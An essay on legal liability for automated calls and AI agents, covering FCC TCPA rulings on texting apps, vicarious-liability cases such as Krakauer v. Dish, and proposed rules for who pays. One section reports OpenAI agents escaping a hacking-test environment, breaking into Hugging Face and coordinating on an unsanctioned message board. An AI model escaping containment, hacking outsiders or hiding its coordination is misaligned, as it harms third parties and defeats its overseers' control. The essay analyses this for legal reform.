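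In its 2015 order the FCC turned this into a test for apps and calling platforms. Under the test, the FCC decides who took the steps to place the call, and whether anyone else was so involved that the law should treat them as having placed it. The FCC said it would consider all the circumstances, including whether a company helped callers fake or hide their numbers and whether it knowingly let clients use its platform for illegal calls.

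### Three apps that sent texts

Glide, a video messaging app that both parties had to install, texted invitations to people in its users' address books. Coffman, who was suing over one of these texts, told the FCC that until late July 2013 the app had invited all of a user's contacts unless the user opted out. Glide replied that its users decided whether to send invitations, when and to whom. The FCC couldn't tell from the filings how the app currently worked, so it ruled that Glide was the caller if the app texted all of a user's contacts with little or no obvious control by the user.

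TextMe, an app that offered free calls and texts between its users, also sent invitations. To send them, a user had to tap "invite your friends", choose all or some of their contacts, and tap another button. TextMe wrote the invitation, which was in effect an advertisement for the app, but the FCC held that the user was the caller.

YouMail, a voicemail app, texted automatic replies to people who had called a user and left a message. The user decided whether to send replies, which categories of callers would get them, and whether to add a note, such as when she would be free to talk. YouMail added a link to its website, where the recipient could opt out of further replies. Here too, the FCC treated the user as the caller.

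| App | Who chose the recipients | Who wrote the text | Who transmitted it | The caller, according to the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glide | The app | The app | The app | Glide |
| TextMe | The user | The app | The app | The user |
| YouMail | The user, by category of caller | Mostly the user | The app | The user |

Of the three middle columns, only the one showing who chose the recipients matches the results. All three companies transmitted the texts, and both Glide and TextMe wrote them, but the FCC found only Glide to be a caller. The FCC called TextMe's control over the wording "a reason for concern", but found that this control mattered less than the user's choices, which "effectively program the cloud-based dialer".

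The FCC reached a similar result for two companies that connect collect calls, one of them for prison inmates. Each plays a recorded message telling the person who answers that someone is calling her collect. A recorded message would normally require her consent. The FCC held that the person who supplied her number made the call and the company only connected it.

The difference between Glide and TextMe can be very small. If an app texts all 200 of a user's contacts by default, the company is the caller. If the user taps a button to invite everyone, he becomes the caller, though the same people get much the same advertisement. At $500 a text, that tap moves $100,000 of possible liability from the company to a user who didn't write the message. His risk was real under the FCC's broad view of autodialers in 2015, but it has mostly disappeared since the Supreme Court narrowed the definition.

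The National Law Review pointed out another weakness of the 2015 test soon after the order came out. The FCC had tailored much of its language to the apps before it, so it was unclear how the test would apply to other technologies. In all three rulings, whoever chose the recipients also decided whether to send the texts at all, so the FCC never had to say which choice matters more. With an AI agent, the two choices are separate. The roofing company decides that the agent should contact people, as TextMe's users did, but it has no more say over whom the agent contacts than Glide's users had.

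### When a seller answers for its telemarketer

A company that didn't initiate a call may still have to pay for it under vicarious liability, which makes one person legally responsible for what another did on their behalf. In 2013 the FCC ruled that this applies to both the do-not-call rules and the bans on autodialed and recorded calls. It borrowed the rules from agency law, the body of judge-made law on when one person acts for another, and described three routes by which a seller can become liable:

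- Actual agency: the seller and the telemarketer have agreed that the telemarketer will act for the seller and under its control.
- Apparent authority: the seller has behaved in a way that leads outsiders to reasonably believe the telemarketer acts for it.
- Ratification: the seller knowingly accepts the benefits of the telemarketer's calls, for example by keeping a telemarketer it knows is making illegal calls.

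A seller isn't liable for a telemarketer's calls just because it benefits from them. As evidence of apparent authority, the FCC listed access to the seller's pricing and customer records, permission to use its name and trademark, and scripts that the seller wrote or approved. It also said a seller is responsible if it knew or should have known that its telemarketer was breaking the law and didn't take effective steps to stop it.

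Dish had proposed a much narrower rule for the do-not-call list, under which a seller would be liable only if it actually knew that a particular consumer was going to get a call. A seller would then be safest if it let someone else choose whom to call and never looked at the list. The FCC rejected the rule because sellers are in the best position to police their telemarketers, while consumers often can't find the telemarketer, or find that it is abroad or has no money. Sellers objected that they would be paying for other companies' misconduct. The FCC answered that they could choose reputable telemarketers, monitor them, and require them by contract to cover any losses.

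Apparent authority fits unwanted calls poorly. It protects people who rely on a reasonable belief about whom they are dealing with, such as a customer who signs a contract with someone wearing the company's badge. Someone who hangs up after two seconds has no belief about anyone's authority, and can't see whether the telemarketer has access to the seller's customer records. The FCC partly solved this by saying that evidence of such access should shift the burden to the seller, which must then show that a reasonable consumer wouldn't have taken the telemarketer for its agent.

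Commissioner Pai, who dissented in part, thought agency law was too narrow for the do-not-call rules. The statute lets people sue over calls "by or on behalf of" the same company, and he read those words to cover a telemarketer that the seller doesn't control. He also thought agency law would clash with the rule that a consumer can sue only after more than one call in a year. If two telemarketers each call her once to sell the same product, and agency law makes the seller responsible for only one of them, she has no claim against anybody. The majority replied that it might adopt a broader reading, but only through a formal rulemaking.

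Dish asked the D.C. Circuit to review part of the ruling. According to Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court Holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA* (2014), the FCC then told the court that its guidance on agency law wasn't binding. The D.C. Circuit (2014) dismissed the petition. Courts could apply agency law on their own, so vicarious liability did not depend on the FCC's guidance. Vicarious liability should therefore survive the Supreme Court's recent decisions against deferring to the FCC better than the 2015 test for apps will.

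### The Navy's recruiting texts

In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a marketing firm that the Navy had hired to run a recruiting campaign by text message. Campbell-Ewald passed the work to Mindmatics, which compiled the list and texted more than 100,000 people, so Campbell-Ewald neither sent the texts nor had anything of its own to sell. The Navy had authorized texts only to people who had opted in, and Jose Gomez sued over a text he said he had never agreed to receive (Justia, *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez*, 2016).

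Campbell-Ewald argued that it had made no calls because it had outsourced the dialing. The Ninth Circuit found this unpersuasive in 2014, in a passage that Severson & Werson quotes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Confirms Consultants and Other Middlemen May Be Vicariously Liable* (2014) observed that the case did not fit the FCC's ruling exactly, because the FCC had written about sellers and this message benefited the Navy. Only Mindmatics, which sent the texts, had chosen the numbers. The court held that a middleman could still be liable if the company that sent the texts was its agent.

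The Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to three. Most of its opinion concerned a settlement offer Gomez had turned down, but the Court also accepted that agency law applies to violations of the act. It rejected Campbell-Ewald's claim to share the federal government's immunity from suit, partly because the firm had violated the Navy's instructions. The case returned to the lower courts without a ruling on whether Campbell-Ewald was liable to Gomez.

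Leaving the choice of targets to someone else can keep a company from being the caller, as it did for TextMe. The company can still be vicariously liable, as Campbell-Ewald could be for texts to people it had never heard of.

### A seller who paid and a seller who didn't

Thomas Krakauer put his number on the national do-not-call registry in 2003. In 2009 Satellite Systems Network (SSN) began calling him to sell Dish subscriptions. He complained to Dish, which put him on its own do-not-call list, and in 2014 he sued Dish on behalf of everyone SSN had called illegally. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.* (2019), a jury found that SSN had been acting as Dish's agent and awarded $400 for each call. The judge found the violations willful and tripled the award from about $20.5 million (Mintz, 2019) to more than $61 million for about 18,000 people.

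Dish had left SSN to make the calls, as EchoStar had left its retailers to choose "whom to solicit", but this time the company lost. The appeals court found considerable evidence of agency, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Dish's contract gave it broad authority over SSN's business, and Dish let SSN use its name and logo. SSN also sold only Dish while it was calling Krakauer.

A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for the seller, Royal Administration Services, in a case about car repair contracts, often called extended warranties. Royal sold the contracts through about 20 marketing firms, including All American Auto Protection. In March 2014, All American called Charles Jones four times, although his number was on the do-not-call registry. He and another man sued both companies. All American fired its lawyers because it expected to go bankrupt, and lost by default, so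 the case against Royal was the plaintiffs' only realistic chance of being paid.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Jones v. Royal Administration Services, Inc* (2018), Royal had a good deal of control over All American. It trained All American's staff, approved their scripts and got weekly sales reports, and its president visited the call center about a dozen times. But its contract expressly forbade robocalls and other illegal methods, and Judge N.R. Smith held that this ruled out actual authority to make the calls. He then applied ten factors that courts use to decide whether a worker is an employee. These include who supplies the tools and who controls the hours, and Royal set neither hours nor quotas.

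Smith gave particular weight to the order of events in a call. All American sold contracts for several companies. Its salespeople first talked a person into the idea of a repair contract, then picked one that suited the person's car and budget. Royal had no control over a call until a salesperson decided to offer its product. When All American called Jones, nobody yet knew whose contract he would hear about, whereas SSN's call to Krakauer was for Dish from the start.

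A seller with a careful contract may still be liable after this decision. The judges didn't consider apparent authority or ratification, because Jones and his fellow plaintiff had dropped both arguments on appeal. In the FCC's view, a ban on illegal calls doesn't defeat apparent authority if only the seller and the telemarketer know about the ban. Jones would still have had trouble arguing apparent authority, since one of the callers said he was with All American.

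Sellers can also avoid liability when contractors stand between them and the sender. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), three lenders had hired a company that buys and sells leads, which had hired another marketing company. The Ninth Circuit held that neither the lenders nor two of the marketing companies were liable for the resulting loan advertisements, according to Burr & Forman's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Vicarious Liability Under the TCPA*. Each additional contractor makes it harder to show that the seller controlled the sender or knew what the sender was doing.

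### Ten thousand calls

Suppose the roofing company hires a call center to find customers, and the call center rents dialing software from a supplier. The system plays a recorded sales pitch to 10,000 cell phones, calling each one once, and none of the people called has agreed to this. The ban on recorded voices applies, so no one has to check whether the dialer has a number generator. At $500 a call, the damages are $5 million.

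Liability is strict, so the people who got the calls don't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. The call center owes $5 million even if it believed that everyone on the list had agreed to the calls, or if an employee loaded the wrong file. A judge may choose to raise that to as much as $15 million, but only if the violations were willful or knowing.

The do-not-call rules are more lenient than the bans on autodialed and recorded calls. They give a seller a defense if it took reasonable care to set up procedures to prevent illegal sales calls, and Pai noted that the bans have no equivalent. Damages under the do-not-call rules are also "up to" $500, which is why Krakauer's jury could award $400.

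The table shows who owes the $5 million in different situations. Where it names two companies, they are jointly liable, so the people called can collect the full amount from either one, but only once.

| What happened | Roofing company | Call center | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call center chose the people and launched the calls, and the roofing company neither authorized them nor knew | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
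| The roofing company told the call center to make the recorded calls (actual agency) | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| The roofing company led people to reasonably believe that the call center spoke for it (apparent authority) | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| The roofing company learned of the calls afterwards and kept the contracts they brought in (ratification) | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
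| The roofing company dictated the list, the script and the time of every call, so that it counts as a caller itself | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| The supplier's software chose the people and called them without the call center's involvement, as Glide did | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |
| The supplier kept serving the call center after the FCC warned it about illegal calls | Depends on agency | $5 million | Possibly $5 million |

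The supplier isn't liable in most rows, although its software dialed every number. The last row comes from a footnote to the 2015 order, in which the FCC said that ignoring a warning from FCC staff could indicate that a platform was taking part in the calls. The FCC compared this to its rule that companies sending faxes for others are liable for illegal advertisements if they are highly involved, or if they know about the advertisements and don't stop them.

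Whether damages are tripled depends on what each company knew. Under ratification, the roofing company has knowingly accepted the benefits of the calls, so the facts that make it liable are also strong evidence that it acted knowingly. Under apparent authority, the company could owe $5 million even if it had forbidden recorded calls. But its managers can't count on avoiding the tripled amount by not asking questions. When Dish said it didn't know about SSN's violations, the Fourth Circuit replied that repeated claims of ignorance about a widespread problem can be a sign that violations are "known, tolerated and even encouraged" (quoted in Manatt's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $61M Award Against Dish*).

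The choice of row matters most when the call center is nearly broke, as All American was. If it has $200,000 and nobody else is liable, the 10,000 people get $20 each instead of $500. If the roofing company is also liable, they can collect the full amount from it. The company's contract, as the FCC recommended, requires the call center to cover its losses, but the company would recover at most $200,000 of the $5 million.

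## When no person chose the target: liability for AI agents

In the Dish and Navy cases, a company had picked the phone numbers, and the courts had to decide who else was liable for the calls. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of a company that nobody at OpenAI had chosen as a target.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a public benchmark that the legal news site Above the Law attributes to researchers at UC Berkeley. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and closed off the test environment except for one link to outside software. The agents escaped through that link into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

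According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were trying to work out how to beat a widely used hacking test, the Examiner reported.

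OpenAI took only one of the five steps in choosing a target, which was to set the goal of a good result on a hacking test, and its agents took the other four. The roofing company wants its agent to contact strangers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to contact nobody outside the test.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

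California is suing OpenAI under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July.

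California can argue that the harm was foreseeable without showing that anyone chose Hugging Face. Courts don't ask whether a driver who speeds past a school chose a child to hit. It is enough that he could have foreseen the kind of harm and roughly who might suffer it. Similarly, California's lawyers need to show that escaped agents were likely to attack somebody's network, and it hardly matters whose.

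OpenAI is right that other labs have had similar trouble, but that is a weak excuse. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations after a mistake left some test environments connected to the internet, according to Cohen and colleagues. Meta blamed an outside testing company for a similar incident. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned of, even though the company argued that hardly any of its competitors gave their crews radios. Repeated incidents also make the next one easier to foresee, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out.

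Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September. The suit may end without a ruling on who owes a hacked company compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said soon after the attack that the company would not sue for the time being, and called for changes to US law, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

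### A chatbot, a hiring screen and a shopping assistant

Companies have already tried to blame their software, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said that a customer could claim the bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it couldn't be liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the argument remarkable, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

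In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that a company is liable for everything its software does, and its rulings don't bind courts. The chatbot also didn't choose a target, because Moffatt contacted the airline.

California has since closed off Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't lead to the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. Courts will have to distinguish the forbidden defense that the agent acted on its own from the permitted one that no careful company would have expected it to act that way, though a lawyer can present much the same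 evidence for both. The law creates no new right to sue, so a victim still needs a claim such as negligence.

Derek Mobley sued Workday over software that helps employers choose among job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that used the software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions.

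In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, let most of the case proceed. Federal discrimination laws count an employer's "agent" as an employer, and she held that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. She wrote that its software was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", as a spreadsheet that filters candidates by an employer's rule would be. The proposed definition of autonomous targeting makes a similar distinction between applying a person's criteria and forming new ones. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decides whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

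*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whose permission an agent needs once it has been told where to go. The AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon objected because the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had consented.

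The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4 in the first appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The customer, not Perplexity, therefore accesses Amazon's computers. In September the court refused to change the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

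The court limited its holding. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still restrict its own customers through its terms of service. It also stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The customer had sent the assistant to Amazon. If she had only asked for the cheapest dishwasher, and the assistant had picked six shops and logged in to each, it would be less obvious that she had accessed all six.

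Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, thinks the opinion invites courts to look at exactly what a provider does to help its users. Past some point that nobody has yet defined, he writes, the provider would become the relevant actor. The FCC once settled a similar question for texting apps by looking at who had chosen the recipients. It held Glide responsible for its app's invitations, but held TextMe's users responsible for theirs. Under that test, Perplexity would be the one accessing any shop the assistant found for itself.

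People suing over AI phone calls have less reason to raise the question, because the ban on artificial voices applies no matter who or what picked the number. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, a seller of software that it said could hold sales calls. The suit concerned promises of earnings and refunds to the small businesses that bought the software, and did not involve the people it might call.

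### Laws that require somebody to have meant it

Hacking law is harder to apply to the Hugging Face break-in than to a shopping trip, because the shopper at least intended a visit to Amazon. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Earlier attacks using AI had a malicious person behind them and some human involvement along the way, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that this one seemed to have neither.

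Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a part of the CFAA that covers recklessness. OpenAI gave capable models a hacking task, weakened their safeguards and left a connection to the outside, which a jury might call reckless. But the clause they cite punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness about the access isn't enough. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this objection and then considers who might have had the required intent. It rules out the model, because that would amount to treating software as a person, and OpenAI, because nobody there told the models to break out or knew that Hugging Face was involved until the attack was over.

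Two older cases seem to help prosecutors, though less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 1991 although he hadn't meant to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let a CFAA claim proceed over a software update Porsche had sent to customers' cars. Neither Morris nor Porsche had to direct each step, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars.

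The Morris case shows that a hacker needn't choose a particular victim. Morris didn't know which machines his program would reach, just as a telemarketer in 1991 didn't know whose number a random dialer would generate. Someone who tells an agent to break into any hospital it can find has the intent the CFAA requires, even if the agent picks the hospital. In July 2026, however, OpenAI did not intend its models to enter any outsider's computer. It wanted them to hack, but only inside a test that it controlled.

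A prosecutor might reply that a company that has lost control of its agents 80 times knows what will happen if it keeps testing. The law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. Suppose one test run in 100 ends with an agent attacking an outside computer, and a company starts 1,000 runs. It should expect about ten attacks, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, would limit this rule to cases in which the harm is practically certain to reach a particular victim or someone in a small group. A factory owner who knows some worker will be hurt over the next ten years hasn't intended the injury. The same limit would protect the AI company, since its victim could be anyone with a computer on the internet.

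Requiring intent can also reward a company for knowing less. An operator who tells an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and never asks how, is further from intending a break-in than one who reads the agent's plans. A court may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but only if he already suspected it.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that laws that depend on a state of mind could leave the use of AI unpunished, and that courts should apply objective standards instead. A court could treat the program as having the intention that a person behaving that way would normally have, or ask whether the people who built and used it had taken reasonable care. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

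Objective standards are easier to accept when the penalty is money. It would be hard to justify sending an engineer to prison for a break-in she neither wanted nor foresaw, even if the law ascribed an intention to her software. Legislators could instead create a separate offense with its own mental element. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether Britain should supplement its 1990 hacking statute with an offense of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm online.

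The effect of a lack of intent depends on whether a law requires intent for liability or only for extra damages. Under the TCPA, the caller's state of mind matters only for tripling the $500 in damages for each call. If an AI agent picks the number and no employee knows, the person called may recover up to $1,000 less. Under the CFAA, a plaintiff who can't show intent loses the whole claim. Judge Lin made a similar distinction in *Mobley*, dismissing the claims of deliberate discrimination but keeping those for disparate impact, which require only that a practice shut out a protected group without good enough reason.

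### Four answers to who should pay

The simplest rule would make the operator liable for its AI agent's acts as an employer is for an employee's. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even ones it has forbidden. If the roofing company would be liable for an employee who called people on the do-not-call registry, then on Ayres and Balkin's principle it should be liable when its agent calls them. The company chose the agent, profits from the calls and can change the instructions at any time.

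An AI agent is more like an employee than like the independent telemarketers in the Dish and Royal cases. Royal's telemarketer, All American Auto Protection, had other clients and could in theory pay its own debts, so the Ninth Circuit had some reason to let Royal rely on a contract that banned illegal calls. An AI agent has no money or business of its own, so if a written instruction to obey the law were enough to protect its operator, there would be nobody to sue.

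The main objection to treating an AI agent like an employee is that it isn't a person. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a computer program can't be an agent, only an instrument of whoever uses it. That distinction can change whether the operator is liable. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, while a driver whose brakes fail without warning usually isn't. An operator would therefore want a court to treat its AI agent as an instrument rather than an employee.

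Employers control people with incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that these methods may not work on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. A small roofing company can't train its agent differently, so it can only give the agent less freedom or decline to use it.

That difficulty is the best argument for suing the developer. An AI developer sees how its model behaves for thousands of customers and can correct a fault for all of them at once. A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. In a product liability case, she would have to show that the model was defective, for example because a safer design was available, and the developer's care might not matter. Florida's attorney general brought both negligence and strict liability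 claims in a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on the public, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

These claims would do little for the widow whom the roofing company's agent found in the death notices. It is hard to call the model defective, because the agent followed its instructions to look for people likely to sign. She also has no injury that negligence law normally recognizes, since one polite call neither hurt her nor damaged her property. Businesses can have the same problem. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover lost income, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. A company that spends a month checking its systems after an AI break-in could face a similar argument about its costs.

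Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Whoever released the agent would pay for the harm, much as the keeper of a tiger or a firm that uses explosives does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities of this kind. Strict liability would also affect choices that a court judging carelessness would never examine, such as how many tests to run. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 risky tests, each with the usual precautions, when 100 would have taught it as much. A court judging negligence would look at the precautions, but under strict liability the lab would also have to pay for any harm caused by the other 900 tests.

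But strict liability gives parties more reason to fight over definitions, as the autodialer law shows. Being careful was no defense to an autodialer claim, so defendants focused on proving that their machines weren't autodialers. If the law made whoever sets an AI agent loose strictly liable, lawyers would fight over what "AI agent" and "set loose" mean. OpenAI developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it clearly set them loose. It's less clear who set the roofing company's agent loose, because the developer released the model, a platform supplied the software around it, and a manager pressed "start".

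The remaining rule would hold liable whichever party can limit the agent's choice of targets most cheaply, an idea from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a platform could spend $50,000 on a filter that stops its agents from using death notices to find customers. That comes to $10 for each of the platform's 5,000 customers. The roofing company could instead pay an employee $45 a day to review 300 names. Under this rule, the platform should pay if it didn't build the filter, but the company should pay if its manager told the agent to look for widows and found a way around the filter.

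To apply this rule, a court would need evidence about everyone's costs, and each defendant would say that another could have prevented the harm more cheaply. A $500 claim is too small to justify that trial. A legislature could spare the victim that trial by making the operator pay the victim first and letting the operator recover from the platform or developer afterwards. The companies would then bear the expense of any dispute about filters.

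The table compares the rules on two cases. In the roofing case, an independent developer built the model, and the agent made illegal sales calls to people on the do-not-call registry.

| Rule | Roofing company's agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator answers as an employer would | Roofing company | OpenAI, if the break-in counts as part of the agents' task |
| Developer answers for negligence or a defect | Nobody, unless the victim proves one of them | OpenAI, if the victim proves one of them |
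| Whoever set the agent loose is strictly liable | Roofing company, platform or developer, depending on the wording | OpenAI |
| Whoever could best limit its targets pays | Depends on what each could have done, and at what cost | OpenAI |

Only OpenAI appears in the last column because it was the developer, platform and operator. The dispute in that case is about whether OpenAI owes anything, whereas a dispute over the roofing company's agent is more likely to be about who pays.

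All four rules also work only if there is someone to sue. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that suing companies won't help with AI agents that have no owner. An operator might prepay for a year of computing and then disappear, leaving its agent running. The developer might be reachable, but if it had published the model for anyone to download, it could not have stopped the agent.

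### Paying with or without a definition of autonomy

A legislature could base liability on the proposed definition of autonomous targeting and make a company pay $500 for every contact whose target no individual chose. Or it could leave autonomy undefined and make a company owe whatever it would owe if an employee had done what its software did. AB 316 goes part of the way towards the second approach, because it prevents defendants from using autonomy as an excuse, regardless of how autonomous the system was.

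The employee rule gives the widow nothing, because an employee may lawfully make one sales call to someone who isn't on the registry. The rule stops the roofing company from gaining by handing the job to software, but it adds nothing to the law that already applies to people. The autonomy rule gives her $500 because the agent picked her. If a manager had approved the criterion the agent used to find her, she would get nothing under either rule.

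For the Hugging Face break-in, the employee rule is more useful. An employee who broke into another company's computers to do well on a test at work would have acted intentionally, and the employer could be liable. A court could treat the agents' conduct the same way, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose. The comparison is strained when 700 agents act together, because employees don't work like that, but a judge can still recognize the break-in as deliberate. Before a rule about autonomous contacts could apply, someone would have to extend it to cover computers as well as people and decide whether routine web searches counted.

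Tying liability to autonomy gives a company a reason to have a person check the agent's choices. Reviewing 300 names costs the roofing company $45, while 300 autonomous contacts would cost it $150,000. The company also has a reason to fake the review, or to pay an employee to approve names without reading them. The employee rule creates neither incentive, because the company owes the same amount whoever chose the targets.

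Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology tend to replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". The autodialer ban is a good example because it did not cover nearly any of the machines that came after the number generator. The ban on artificial voices, which Congress wrote in the same year, is a partial counterexample because the FCC could apply it to AI voices without changing its text. But people can hear an artificial voice, while a definition of autonomy describes a process that usually only the company's records can show.

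The definition is best used to determine who must keep those records, while the employee rule determines who pays. Mistakes in applying the definition would then cost less. If a court wrongly classified a gym's promotion to 10,000 customers as autonomous, the gym would have to keep a log, whereas it would owe $5 million under a rule that made the $500 depend on autonomy.
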